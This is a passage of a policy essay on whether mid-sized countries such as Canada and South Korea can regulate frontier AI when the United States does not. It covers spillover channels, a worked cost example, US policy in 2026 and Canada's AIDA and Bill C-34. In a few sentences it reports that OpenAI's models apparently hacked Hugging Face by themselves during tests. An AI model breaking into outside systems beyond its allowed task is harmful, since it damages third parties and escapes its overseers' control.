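# Can a mid-sized country regulate frontier AI when its larger neighbour does not?

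## What a national rule on frontier AI can reach, and how a neighbour can weaken it

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at any given time. A handful of companies, most of them American, make these models, and people in nearly every country use them to write software, look things up and run errands online. A country's laws mostly apply only within its borders. Canada, South Korea and Britain have AI laboratories, start-ups and millions of users, and their parliaments can pass whatever AI laws they like. But the strongest models on sale there come from the United States, where the federal government has so far refused to put binding safety rules on the companies that build them. It is unclear whether a country in that position can keep stricter rules than the United States. Governments have faced similar problems with taxes, privacy, news, banks and cars.

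Because the frontier moves, lawmakers need something they can measure. California's legislators chose a *training compute threshold*, a number of calculations (floating-point operations, or FLOP) used to train a model, above which a law's duties begin. Their threshold is 10^26 FLOP, and the main duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, according to CERRE's *AI Governance and Geopolitics* (2026), a report from a Brussels think tank to which Amazon and Microsoft, among others, gave support or input. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an order President Donald Trump issued in June, instead has the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals-intelligence service, decide which models count as "covered frontier models", based on classified tests of their hacking ability. The two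 methods may cover different models. For example, a fairly small model that is unusually good at hacking could fall below California's threshold but above the NSA's. Of the two, only California's is easy for another country to copy, because the NSA's tests are secret.

A *mid-sized AI country* has real AI research, firms and users, but it lacks the leading developers and a market too important for them to give up. South Korea is among the strongest of the group. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) cites the South Korean science ministry's count of "notable" models in 2025, which is based on a list kept by the research group Epoch AI and includes 59 American, 35 Chinese and eight South Korean models. Eight is a lot for a country of that size, but none of the Korean models matches the best American or Chinese ones. Britain is hard to classify because Google DeepMind has its headquarters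 in London but answers to an American parent. Writers also disagree about which countries belong. Brookings counts Europe among its "middle powers", while CERRE treats the European Union separately and groups Britain, Canada, Japan and Singapore together, though it admits that they are not very alike. CERRE's grouping is more useful here because the EU's market is several times larger than that of any of those four countries, and market size matters a great deal to whether a country can regulate frontier developers.

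### What a rule can take hold of

A law can bind developers who work in the country. It can also bind anyone who offers a model there, wherever the company is based. This is an *extraterritorial rule*, one that binds companies abroad because they sell to, or affect, people at home. A law can also bind the organisations that use models, such as hospitals, banks, employers and government offices.

Lawmakers also regulate AI for different reasons. Often they want to protect people at home from harms such as an unfair loan decision or a chatbot that gives a child dangerous advice. Sometimes they want companies to build models differently, with more testing before release or better security around the weights (the file of numbers that makes up a trained model). Some of the worst harms they worry about start abroad, such as a foreign criminal using a foreign model to attack a hospital network.

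| The rule binds | Protecting users at home | Changing how models are built | Preventing harm that starts abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers in the country | Weakly, since most people there use foreign models | Only for local developers, who are rarely at the frontier | No |
| Models offered in the country | Yes, as long as the developer stays | Only if the market is worth more to the developer than the change costs | Hardly, since attackers can get their model elsewhere |
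| Organisations that use models | Yes | Slightly, through what large buyers insist on | In part, by making targets harder to break into |

A mid-sized country is well placed to regulate what is in the left-hand column, especially the bottom cell. Hospitals, bank branches and schools cannot move away to avoid a rule, and they already have inspectors and licences. CERRE reports that Colorado adopted an act with a rule of this type in May 2026, containing provisions for people to request a human review of an automated decision. The duty applies to the decision, regardless of who built the software or where.

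Changing how models are built is much harder, because they are built abroad. The country can only make good practice a condition of sale, and a developer may decide that the sale isn't worth it. Large buyers also have a little influence. A health service that refuses to buy any model without an outside safety test, for example, gives developers a reason to commission one.

A domestic rule does very little about harm that starts abroad. The attacker does not need to buy a model in the victim's country, and the harm may not involve a model that anyone has put on sale. Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems* reports that in July 2026 members of both American parties introduced a bill on dangerous AI systems and cited a case in which OpenAI's models had, inadvertently and by themselves, hacked the AI start-up Hugging Face. A condition of sale does not cover what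 a company's models do during its own tests. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) argues that middle powers cannot regulate themselves out of an AI cyber crisis in advance.

A mid-sized country can still make targets harder to hack by obliging hospitals and power companies to patch their systems. But the best tools for finding the holes are frontier models. When Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, judged its Mythos model too good at hacking for public release, it gave access to 12 partners, mainly American technology companies and banks, and to some 40 other organisations. Britain's government testers also got access, and Anthropic offered it to the EU after talks. Most other governments got none. To find and fix these holes, a country needs its supplier's goodwill more than it needs authority over the supplier, and the two can conflict.

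### Five ways across the border

*Regulatory spillover* is the effect of one country's rules, or lack of them, on what another country can enforce. It occurs mostly through five channels.

Companies, investors and skilled people can move to the place with looser rules. This *relocation* makes sense only if the rule depends on where the work happens. A start-up that trains models in Toronto can escape a Canadian duty on developers by moving to Austin, but it would still face a duty on everyone who sells in Canada, since it will presumably still want Canadian customers. *Leakage* is the share of a rule's effect that such shifts undo. If a law stops ten risky training runs at home and six of them go ahead abroad, leakage is 60 percent. Fear of relocation can also stop a rule from being adopted at all. Even in California, where the leading developers are based, the governor vetoed SB 1047 in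 2024 because he worried about its effect on the state's AI industry. The bill would have required safety testing, outside audits and a "kill switch" for the largest models.

*Withdrawal* is a company's decision to stop offering a product in a country instead of complying there. It is a natural response to a rule on models offered in the country, and it is easy to threaten. The country's users lose a product they chose to pay for, and they may not end up any safer. Brookings says that Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download, come close to the frontier and cost very little to obtain. People who lose an American model may well turn to one of those, and then the regulator has no seller to fine. This is another form of leakage, in which users switch models after the company has left.

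Governments can also respond with *retaliation*, meaning tariffs or other penalties imposed because of another country's rules, as Canada learned from its digital services tax. Brookings lists measures Washington could use if middle powers tried to build AI capacity together: licence conditions on advanced chips, tighter terms in cloud contracts, pressure through security relationships, and tariffs under Section 232, the part of American trade law that allows them on national-security grounds. That list concerns industrial policy, and safety law might provoke less anger or more; there is no good way to tell in advance. A company will not spend more to resist a country's rule than the country is worth to it, but a government's retaliation has no such limit and can extend to unrelated goods, such as a tariff on cars in response to a rule about software.

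An *access cut-off* is an order from a supplier's home government that stops foreigners from using the supplier's product. Washington issued one in June 2026 that covered two of Anthropic's models, and later lifted it. A cut-off can affect a country that doesn't regulate AI, but it also weakens the rules of countries that do. A regulator's main threat is to close the market to a developer who misbehaves, and that threat is empty if the developer's home government has already cut off access. A government that fears another cut-off also has a reason to stay on good terms with Washington, for example by dropping a bill that Washington opposes.

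A country is also bound by *treaty limits*, the promises it has already made. CUSMA, the trade agreement between Canada, the United States and Mexico, has been in force since 2020, and its digital trade chapter restricts some of what an AI law might demand. Such limits tend to take effect early and out of public view, when an official strikes a clause from a draft. Looser commitments may have the same effect. Brookings recounts an August 2026 Reuters report on a draft State Department letter about Pax Silica, the American-led pact on AI supply chains. According to the draft, a country could not combine membership with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". The obvious target was a new Chinese-led organisation, but the wording would also cover a joint project of middle powers unconnected to China. Reuters could not find out whether the letter would be sent, so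 it is evidence of little more than what some officials were thinking.

Some of these channels would remain open even if Congress passed a strict safety law. Developers would no longer have a reason to relocate to the United States, and they would have little reason to withdraw from the smaller country's market, since they would already have paid for compliance at home. But the US government could still use retaliation, cut-offs and treaty limits as readily as before.

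### When strict rules travel

Strict rules in one place sometimes push laxer places to tighten theirs, which the political scientist David Vogel called the *California effect* in *Trading Up* (1995). American federal law allowed California to set tighter limits on car exhaust than the national ones, and later allowed other states to adopt California's limits. Carmakers wanted to keep selling in California, so they built cars that met its limits. Once they had paid for the engineering, they had little reason to fight the same standard elsewhere, and some reason to welcome it, because it put rivals who had not paid at a disadvantage. Vogel described a similar pattern among German carmakers, who had already met American limits for the sake of their exports and then supported stricter limits in Europe.

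The *Brussels effect* occurs when companies adopt a large market's strict rule worldwide because they find one standard cheaper than two. No foreign parliament has to agree. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, developed the idea in a 2012 article and a 2020 book, both called *The Brussels Effect*. She sets five conditions. The market must be large, and its government must have both the capacity to write and enforce detailed rules and the will to make them strict. The targets must be inelastic, meaning that whatever the rule covers cannot escape it by moving. Production must be non-divisible, meaning that the company cannot cheaply make one version for the strict market and another for everyone else.

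A mid-sized country might plausibly account for about 3 percent of a frontier developer's sales, since Britain, Canada and South Korea each produce somewhere between 1.5 and 3.5 percent of the world's output. That market is too small to make the developer comply, at least with any rule that costs the developer real money.

It does better on capacity than one might expect. Testing a frontier model takes a team of specialists and the developer's cooperation, which is a good deal less than the EU's apparatus for regulating everything from chemicals to cheese. Britain's AI Security Institute is an *AI safety institute*, meaning a government body that tests advanced models and advises on their risks, and in April 2026 it published its own evaluation of how Mythos performed in simulated cyberattacks. (It could do so because Anthropic let it in. Capacity to test is different from power to insist.)

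Mid-sized countries can regulate strictly, but most have so far chosen not to. CERRE finds that middle powers prefer soft law and international harmonisation. Even when a country is willing to regulate, its rule changes a developer's behaviour only if the developer is not already following a stricter one elsewhere. A Canadian rule milder than the EU's AI Act would therefore do little to change how anyone builds a model.

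Inelasticity varies across the rules in the table. Bradford contrasts consumer markets, which stay where they are, with capital, which can move. A company cannot avoid a rule about selling to Canadians by moving an office, but it can avoid a rule about laboratories by moving the laboratory.

Non-divisibility helps a large market regulate AI but hinders a small one. A developer trains a model once, at great expense, and sells it everywhere, so it cannot follow a rule about training only in the country that made the rule. This gives the EU power, because a developer that changes its training to comply there changes the model it sells worldwide. In a small market, the developer must weigh the worldwide cost of the change against a small share of its profits. Most changes made after training can be limited to one country, where a developer can filter answers, switch off a feature, post a warning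 or postpone a launch. Sorting users by nationality is harder than sorting them by location. In June Anthropic could not tell in real time who was a foreign national, and shut the two models off for everybody. The rules that a small market can enforce therefore tend to be those that affect only that market, since changing a model for the whole world tends to cost the developer more than the market is worth.

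### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose, using invented figures, that a developer sells $40 billion of AI services a year and keeps 30 percent as profit. A mid-sized country accounts for 3 percent of its sales, or $1.2 billion, and so for $360 million of its profit. The country's parliament passes a law requiring the developer to write safety reports, open a local office and answer the regulator's questions, which costs the developer $50 million a year. The developer objects but complies, because leaving would cost it about seven times as much.

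Now parliament also bars the developer from releasing a new model anywhere in the world until the country's inspectors have had it for three months. The developer normally sells $10 billion in three months. If $4 billion of this goes to rivals while the other customers wait or keep using the old model, the delay costs $1.2 billion in profit at a 30 percent margin. That is more than the $360 million the developer would lose by leaving the country, so it withdraws.

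The break-even point is easy to find. Write *S* for the developer's yearly sales, *m* for its margin, *s* for the country's share, *L* for the sales it loses through the delay and *C* for the cost of paperwork. The developer stays if

*s* × *m* × *S* > *m* × *L* + *C*.

If we ignore the paperwork cost, the margin drops out and the condition becomes *s* > *L*/*S*, which here is 4/40, or 10 percent. Including the $50 million paperwork cost raises it to 10.4 percent. Only a market that makes up about a tenth or more of the developer's sales could impose that delay on the world.

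If the delay happened only once, the country's $360 million a year would pay for it in three years and four months, and a patient company might stay. But frontier developers release new models more than once a year, so the cost would recur. The country could also ask for less. If it forbids release only within its own borders until the tests are over, the developer loses roughly 3 percent of the $4 billion, or $120 million in sales and $36 million in profit, and would almost certainly accept that. The country would get its tests, but it would have only older models for three months and no say over what the rest of the world receives in the meantime. Alternatively, four countries of this size could pass the same law. Together they would account for 12 percent of sales, which in theory is enough to impose the worldwide delay as long as all four keep the law.

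### American policy in December 2026

How much stricter a neighbour's rules are than American ones could change, because the American rules are unsettled. Congress has passed no major law on AI. In 2025 the House of Representatives included a moratorium on state AI laws in a large budget bill, but the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. Trump then targeted state AI laws by executive order.

In the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), dated 11 December, Trump told the attorney general to set up a task force whose sole job is to challenge state AI laws. The commerce secretary had 90 days to publish a list of "onerous" ones. States on that list would lose part of their federal broadband money, and agencies were to look into attaching similar conditions to other grants. Trump also told his advisers to draft a federal law that would override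 state AI laws, except those on child safety, data centres and government's own use of AI. He objected that states sometimes regulate beyond their own borders, a complaint that foreign trade ministries would recognise.

The attorney general announced the task force on 9 January 2026 in a memo to Justice Department staff, *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026). Colorado, the only state whose law Trump had singled out in the order, came under pressure first. Its act required developers of "high-risk" systems to guard against algorithmic discrimination. Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block the act on 9 April, and the federal government joined the case on xAI's side later that month (Axios, *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law*, 2026). The law firm Proskauer, in *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law* (2026), thought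 this was the first federal attempt to strike down a state AI law since the order. Yet in June the Associated Press saw no sign that the White House had carried out its threat to take a state to court (ABC News, *Trump tried to block state AI regulations*, 2026). The two accounts are consistent only if the Associated Press was not counting lawsuits started by others.

Colorado gave way in any case, rewriting the act on 14 May and dropping the duties on risk management and impact assessment. Sequeira (2026), in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*, calls this a repeal, while CERRE calls it a substantial modification. A federal proposal of July 2026 still cited the Colorado law as an example of what was wrong.

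The frontier laws have fared better. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires large developers to publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, decide on release, protect their models and handle serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act was at first closer to the bill that California's governor had vetoed, but the state amended it to follow SB 53, apparently to spare developers two sets of rules. This is an example of the California effect within the United States. In June 2026 a third such bill awaited the Illinois governor's decision. It would also require an independent auditor to check whether developers follow their own policies. The Associated Press found that state legislators, including Republicans, had introduced more AI bills in 2026 than the year before. State attorneys general have also used existing law. According to Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC*, eight of them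 sued OpenAI under ordinary consumer protection law on 14 October, accusing it of marketing ChatGPT as safe while rushing its safety tests.

A national law that required the same publications as California's SB 53 would cost developers almost nothing extra, so they would be very unlikely to withdraw over it. It would also add little to safety, except that the country's own regulator could demand the documents, and would keep that right if a court struck down SB 53 or Congress overrode it.

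Trump's order of 2 June 2026 sets up a voluntary arrangement for giving the federal government access to new models. Developers can ask whether a model counts as a covered frontier model, give the government access to it and choose together with officials which "trusted partners" should have it early. The government's access lasts up to 30 days before the developer gives the model to those other partners, which may be well before public release. Many press accounts instead described a 30-day test before release, including Cameron (2026), *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*. By its own terms, the order does not authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance. Whether the arrangement is voluntary in practice is in dispute. In September an ethics watchdog sued for records of what it called a "secret de facto regulatory regime" for frontier models, according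 to Law360's *Watchdog Sues To Unmask Feds' 'Secret' Frontier AI Review*.

In Congress the most developed proposal comes from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that their 269-page discussion draft of June 2026 would require developers with more than $500 million in revenue to publish safety frameworks or face fines of up to $1 million a day. It would also bar states from regulating the development of models for three years. The frameworks would cover any foreseeable risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or of doing more than $1 billion in damage. A document from Trahan's office described the Californian, New York and Illinois frontier laws as "federalized". Safety groups objected that the bill would turn the states' minimum standards into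 a maximum. In July Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, which covers only frontier models and includes independent audits and incident reporting. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) lists Trahan among the bill's cosponsors. The July bill that followed the Hugging Face case would let the Department of Homeland Security order the shutdown of systems capable of catastrophic harm.

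Any of these bills that has not passed by early January lapses with the old Congress. Democrats won the November elections and will control both chambers of the new Congress (Smith 2026, *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*). Writing for the Cato Institute, a think tank that favours light regulation, Londono (2026) argues in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* that members have an appetite for heavy rules and that the president is ready to veto them. Overriding a veto takes two thirds of both chambers. A federal law similar to SB 53 looks possible in 2027 because the idea has had support in both parties, but a licensing system does not look possible while Trump is in office.

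"Deregulating" still describes what the US federal government requires of developers for public safety. There is no binding duty to test a model, and the June order disclaims any intention of creating one. But the states are adding rules, and CERRE argues that it would be a mistake to read federal policy as free-market thinking, because Washington now wants to steer the whole chain from chips and power plants to exports. CERRE even says that the American approach is moving towards the Chinese one. That seems too strong for a government that still leaves the testing of new models to voluntary agreement, but the export controls support the general point. So does a new Justice Department task force that will coordinate criminal and civil cases involving AI (Dille, 2026, *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse*).

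Antitrust law is the oddest instance, because here Washington was defending a rule that makes it legally risky for AI companies to slow down development together. By October 2026 AI companies had asked Congress and federal regulators for an exemption. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports the administration's response.

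## Canada's artificial intelligence bill and what replaced it, 2022 to 2026

Canada tried to regulate AI before the United States had a settled federal policy on it. On 16 June 2022, five months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, the government introduced Bill C-27, which included the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA). The bill died in January 2025, and Canada still has no general law on AI. The United States had little to do with the bill's failure, but it probably had some influence on the decision not to revive it.

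### What the bill required

AIDA mostly covered "high-impact" AI systems. Whoever was responsible for one would have to assess and reduce the risks of harm and biased output, check that the precautions worked, publish a plain-language description and tell the industry minister about serious harm. A new AI and Data Commissioner would help the minister enforce this. The bill also made it an offence to use or supply an AI system likely to cause serious harm, according to the law firm Blakes.

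The bill left the cabinet to decide later which systems were high-impact. It would do so through regulations, which are the detailed rules ministers write after Parliament passes a law. In a debate recorded on openparliament.ca, one MP called this a tautology because the bill defined a high-impact system as one that "meets the criteria for a high-impact system that are established in regulations". A commentary read out in the House, also on openparliament.ca, described the draft as far less prescriptive than the EU's AI Act. This was partly deliberate, because ministers wanted to be able to adjust the rules as the technology changed. The Government of Canada's *Canada Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (Companion document)* presented the bill as a first step towards a regulatory system.

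Under the bill, a company that broke its duties risked a fine of up to C$10 million or 3 percent of its global revenue, whichever was greater. For the serious-harm offence, the maximum was C$25 million or 5 percent, and individuals could go to prison. However, a company could not tell from the bill whether it was covered.

The government tried to fix this in November 2023. In a letter to the House of Commons committee studying the bill, the Minister of Innovation, Science and Industry (2023), François-Philippe Champagne, proposed amendments that replaced much of AIDA's text. They listed seven classes of high-impact use:

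- hiring, pay and dismissal
- decisions on whether someone gets a service, and at what price
- identifying people, or judging their behaviour or state of mind, from biometric data
- moderating and ranking content online
- health care and emergency services
- decisions by courts and tribunals
- police work

Most of these are decisions that organisations make inside Canada, so Canada could have enforced this part of AIDA on its own more easily than the rest.

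The amendments also covered general-purpose systems, which the original bill had not mentioned. Before first putting one on the market, a developer would have had to assess the harm that foreseeable uses could do, take precautions and test them, allow for human oversight, and describe the system's abilities and limits in plain language. It would also have had to make its best efforts to let people identify AI-made text, images, audio and video with free tools. A qualified outsider would then have checked all of this. Whoever ran the system would have had to watch for serious harm and report it. If a developer changed a system enough to create new risks, it would have counted as a new system and gone through the checks again. California's SB 53, passed two years later, does not require an outside audit.

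The amended bill still had several weaknesses as a law on frontier AI. It had no training compute threshold or revenue floor, so a three-person start-up with a general-purpose chatbot would have come under the same section as OpenAI. A consolidated text in Deeth Williams Wall's *Proposed Amendments to Part 3 of Bill C-27* (2023) defines harm as injury, property damage or economic loss to an individual, even though the minister justified the new duties by pointing to "societal-scale risks". The duties began only when a company put a system on the market or into use, so Canada would have had no say over tests and research before release. OpenAI's models were at that stage when they broke into Hugging Face in July 2026.

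Under the amendments, a general-purpose system had to meet nine requirements before release. All but one, the duty to test the precautions, depended at least partly on rules that the cabinet had not yet written.

Frontier developers probably would not have left Canada over the bill's duties. These applied to offering a system in Canada, so a developer that found the checks slow could have released its model elsewhere first. For the hypothetical developer in the previous section, even three such delays a year, of three months each, would cost about $108 million, well below the $360 million it earned in Canada. Outside audits would add to that, but they would have to be very expensive to make leaving worthwhile.

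### Why it failed

The bill took ten months to pass second reading, the House's vote in principle, and went to committee in April 2023, according to Fasken's *Bill C-27* (2023). The full amendments arrived seven months later. On 6 January 2025 Prime Minister Justin Trudeau announced that he would resign and had Parliament prorogued, which ended the session and all bills still before it, including this one. Trudeau's reasons had nothing to do with AI, and they do not explain why a bill that ministers described as urgent was still in committee after two and a half years.

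The evidence for vague drafting is the strongest, because it comes from the government. Champagne, the minister sponsoring the bill, acknowledged in a letter 17 months after introducing it that the most consistent request from both stakeholders and parliamentarians was for "more clarity in the Bill".

The drafting was worse because the government held no public consultation on AIDA before introducing it. The feedback that Champagne answered in his letter all came after June 2022. Questions that officials would normally settle before drafting, such as which systems to cover and who in the supply chain is responsible for what, therefore came up in committee. Sharing a bill with a large reform of privacy law also slowed AIDA. According to McCarthy Tétrault's *The Dawn of AI Law*, this was Ottawa's second attempt at that reform. The committee took the privacy part first and had not reached the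 AI part when the session ended.

Companies warned that regulation would drive investment away. Tobi Lütke, who runs the Canadian e-commerce company Shopify, objected even to a voluntary code of conduct for generative AI that Champagne issued in September 2023. He said Canada should let other countries regulate while inviting people to come and build in Canada. The amendments also gave businesses several changes they had asked for. They exempted research and development, brought definitions closer to those of the EU and the OECD (a club of mostly rich countries), and divided the duties between those who build systems and those who run them.

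But the same amendments added the duties on general-purpose systems, so the government was not simply retreating. Champagne also used the investment argument in favour of the bill, writing that failure to pass it would create uncertainty and make Canada unattractive to investors. Nobody can check either forecast, since the law never took effect. The warnings shaped the bill and may have delayed it, but there is no good evidence that they caused it to fail.

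The change of government in Washington came too late to explain the bill's death, since Donald Trump took office on 20 January 2025, two weeks after the prorogation. For most of the time that AIDA was in Parliament, the United States was also moving toward regulating AI. In October 2023, four weeks before Champagne sent his amendments, President Joe Biden ordered developers of models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP to report their safety tests to the federal government. Trump's election victory in November 2024 may have weakened support for the bill in Ottawa during its last two months, but by then it had been in committee for a year and a half.

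American policy had more influence on what happened next. The Liberals won the April 2025 election under a new leader, Mark Carney, and could have introduced a better AI bill. Instead, Evan Solomon, whom Carney made Canada's first AI minister, said in June 2025, in his first speech in the job, that Canada had put too much weight on warnings and regulation. He added that it was hard for Canada to go ahead alone because neither the United States nor China wanted constraints. His explanation describes regulatory spillover. The government also gave up its digital services tax that month, under threat from Trump.

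Even so, I think Washington explains only part of the decision. Solomon's argument applies to rules on building models, which Canada can't enforce alone. But the government also dropped the rules on hiring, health care and policing, which would have worked whatever the Americans did. The likelier reasons for dropping those were domestic, namely a bad experience with AIDA and a new minister who cared more about economic growth.

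### What replaced it

In June 2026 the government introduced an AI strategy, an online safety bill and a privacy bill within about two weeks (Karadeglija, *Here's what you need to know about Ottawa's new policies*, 2026). The strategy, "AI for All", came first, on 4 June. It includes more than C$2 billion in spending (Global Government Forum, *Canada publishes new national AI strategy with focus on trust and sovereignty*, 2026). This time officials had consulted the public beforehand and received more than 11,000 submissions.

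The main goal of the Government of Canada's *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026) is to get Canadians to use AI. It sets a target of 60 percent of businesses using AI by 2034, up from 12 percent. It cites an international survey that ranked Canada 42nd of 47 countries for trust in AI, and reports that half of Canadians see AI as a threat to humanity. Ministers concluded that people will not adopt AI until they feel safe with it. That reasoning favours measures against harms the public can see, such as deepfakes and manipulative chatbots, over measures against risks inside AI laboratories in California.

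The strategy's largest safety item is $50 million for the Canadian AI Safety Institute, which the government opened in November 2024. The institute is to track new risks, do technical research and publish evaluations of models. Its funding is at most a fortieth of the strategy's spending, and equals what the government set aside to help artists and other creators use AI. The strategy does not require developers to give the institute access. The government also promises a "Trusted AI" certificate for products, work on watermarks, support for technical standards, and cooperation with frontier companies on cyber threats, but none of these measures places obligations on developers.

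Canada has also joined Germany in funding LawZero, a non-profit that the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio founded in Montreal in 2025. Bengio wants to build an AI that explains and predicts without pursuing goals of its own, and that could act as a check on AI agents. Such research suits a mid-sized country because developers can adopt a useful safety method without having to obey Canadian law, though they can also ignore the method.

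The binding rules are in Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, which would create a Digital Safety Commission and impose duties on social media platforms and AI chatbots. Public debate has mostly been about its ban on social media accounts for under-16s. Osler's *Bill C-34 at a glance* (2026) describes the chatbot duties. If a user talks of suicide or of killing someone, the chatbot must break off at once and direct the person to a crisis service staffed by people. Operators must reduce the risk that a chatbot poses as a person or a licensed professional, or uses "manipulative engagement techniques" to make users emotionally dependent on it. They must also file safety plans with the Commission and publish them.

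These duties would apply to the American developers only insofar as they run popular chatbots. The bill covers publicly accessible systems that hold human-like conversations and can simulate a lasting relationship. This probably includes ChatGPT and probably excludes models that businesses can use only through a programming interface. The bill lists seven kinds of harmful content, including child sexual abuse material, incitement to violence and terrorist content, but the list does not clearly cover help with hacking a hospital.

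A company could meet most of these requirements with filters and extra software for Canadian users, without changing how it trains a model, so it has little reason to leave. Another reason to comply is the fines, which run up to C$10 million or 3 percent of global revenue for a violation, and up to C$20 million or 5 percent for an offence such as defying an order. For the hypothetical developer with $40 billion in sales, 3 percent is $1.2 billion, as much as it sells in the country in a year. Nichols (2026), in *AI minister affirms Canada will have tech super-regulator “with teeth”*, reports that Solomon has called the Commission "a regulator with teeth".

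| | AIDA with the 2023 amendments | Bill C-34 | Law in force, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assessing a model's risks | Required before first release | Required of chatbots, for harmful content and behaviour | Not required |
| Outside check | By a qualified third party | Operators file safety plans with the Commission | None |
| AI in hiring, services and policing | Covered | Not covered | General privacy and human rights law |
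| Research and internal use before release | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Highest fine for a company | C$25 million or 5% of global revenue | C$20 million or 5% of global revenue | None specific to AI |

Bill C-34 shares AIDA's main defect of leaving key issues to regulation. Cabinet would decide how many users make a chatbot subject to the law, and could add further duties. In *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?*, University of Ottawa law professor Geist (2026) counts dozens of such issues and reports one MP's defence that settling them all in the text would take a 1,500-page bill. In June, the law firm DLA Piper (2026) expected the rules to take several years to come into effect, even if Parliament moved quickly.

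The bill's prospects are better than AIDA's were, because the Liberals now have a majority. According to MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026), the committee had one day of testimony left in early December and will turn to amendments in the new year. One witness, the Calgary law professor Emily Laidlaw, asked MPs to specify in the bill what a safety plan must cover, so that companies would know from the start. The bill could face another domestic obstacle if a court objects to parts of it on free speech grounds.

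### What binds a frontier developer in Canada today

Canada has replaced its artificial intelligence bill with very little that is specific to AI. No Canadian law requires a frontier developer to test a model, publish a safety policy, report an incident or tell the government before a release. When ministers introduced Bill C-34, the Government of Canada said that "very little" in current law requires online services to prevent harm before it happens.

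Canada's general laws still apply to AI. The federal privacy act covers what developers do with Canadians' personal information, but the privacy commissioner cannot fine them. He found this year that Elon Musk's company X had broken the law over deepfakes made with its Grok chatbot. Companies are also liable for misleading advertising and discrimination, and people can sue for negligence. Software that counts as a medical device needs approval from the health ministry. Quebec goes further than Ottawa. Since 2023, its privacy law has required organisations to tell people when a computer alone has made a decision about them and to let them put their case to a member of staff. Colorado kept similar requirements when it rewrote its AI act.

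Champagne's voluntary code still exists, and so do the promises developers make in their own safety policies. Canadians also get some protection from California's SB 53, because developers publish the same documents for everyone. But if a developer ignored its published policy, a Canadian regulator would have no frontier safety law to enforce.

### Coordinate or legislate

Stevenson and da Mota make the best argument for the new course in *Canada Cannot Compete on AI Regulation, but It Can Coordinate It*, an essay for the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank. They argue that Canada, unlike the EU, is too small a market to impose its rules on foreign companies, so a separate Canadian rulebook would mostly burden Canadian firms. More than 98 percent of the country's technology firms are small or very small, and 85 percent have fewer than ten employees and no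 compliance department. Those that sell abroad already have to meet several sets of foreign rules.

Stevenson and da Mota propose that Canada connect the existing systems instead. An assessment done in one country could count in another, companies could test a product against several countries' rules at once, and regulators could accept the same paperwork. The proposal would keep Canadian rules where the country has particular needs, such as online harms, banking, Indigenous data and the French language.

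The essay makes a good case against AIDA as a general law for Canadian start-ups, but a weaker one against duties on frontier developers, who are few, rich and mostly foreign. A law with California's revenue floor of $500 million would exempt nearly every company the essay is concerned with. Under mutual recognition, a European audit can count in Canada only if Canada requires an audit. Without that requirement, the Canadian regulator has no right to see the foreign certificate. A short law that accepted proof of compliance with European or Californian rules would solve this problem.

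Critics of the government mostly say it has asked for too little. The Canadian Press called the strategy "light on timelines and details" in CFJC Today's *5 things you need to know about Canada's new AI strategy* (2026). Wyatt Tessari L'Allié, who founded the advocacy group AI Governance and Safety Canada, called the chatbot rules an important first step whose worth depends on the details, according to The Canadian Press' *Feds' AI bill good 'first step'* (2026). Similarly, the government's September framework for data centres asks companies to build responsibly but does not require it, as Nichols notes.

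The American reaction to the strategy was mostly friendly. Global News' *U.S. says it supports Canada’s sovereign AI goals, wants more partnership* reports that the US embassy in Ottawa, at a policy briefing in July 2026, backed Canada's plans for "sovereign" AI, meaning computing power, data and models under Canadian control. The briefing also exposed key differences between the two governments, particularly on trust and safety. The strategy was easy for Washington to support because it imposes no duties on American developers, and American companies can expect to sell Canada many of the chips for its new computers. A Canadian bill with duties on frontier developers would be a better test of how much disagreement Washington will tolerate.

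Ottawa has shown more concern about frontier AI since then. In September, after heads of leading AI companies called for action on the risks and Trump opposed it, Solomon said that Canada was "advocating alongside our partners" (The Canadian Press, *AI minister says Canada working ‘alongside’ partners on AI safety*, 2026). Carney had by then discussed the idea of an international Technology Stability Board with other leaders. In November, Solomon spoke of his concerns about the "frontier of AI" and called Canadians' safety the government's "number one priority" (Jäger, *Minister shares concerns about ‘frontier of AI’*, 2026). He has not proposed a law on frontier AI.

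## South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea's National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act on 26 December 2024, eleven days before Canada's AI bill died. The country was in a constitutional crisis. President Yoon Suk Yeol had declared martial law three weeks earlier, and the Assembly had already impeached him. The act, which merged 19 bills, still passed with overwhelming support from both sides, as Choi recounts in *Analyzing South Korea's Framework Act on the Development of AI*. It took effect on 22 January 2026, making South Korea the first country after the members of the EU to have a comprehensive AI law.

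The act was easy to agree on partly because it is largely industrial policy. KLRI (2026), the state institute that translates Korean statutes, lists 43 numbered articles, of which only six (31 to 36) deal with companies' duties. In many of the others, the government promises help with data centres, training data, start-ups and skilled staff.

### What companies have to do

The act imposes duties on companies that develop AI or build products with it, but not on those who only use the products. A cabinet regulation called the enforcement decree fills in the details, and the Ministry of Science and ICT administers the act. The Korean law firm Shin & Kim's *AI Basic Act Update* (2026) sets out the duties and penalties article by article.

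| Duty | Who has it | What it involves | If the company fails |
|---|---|---|---|
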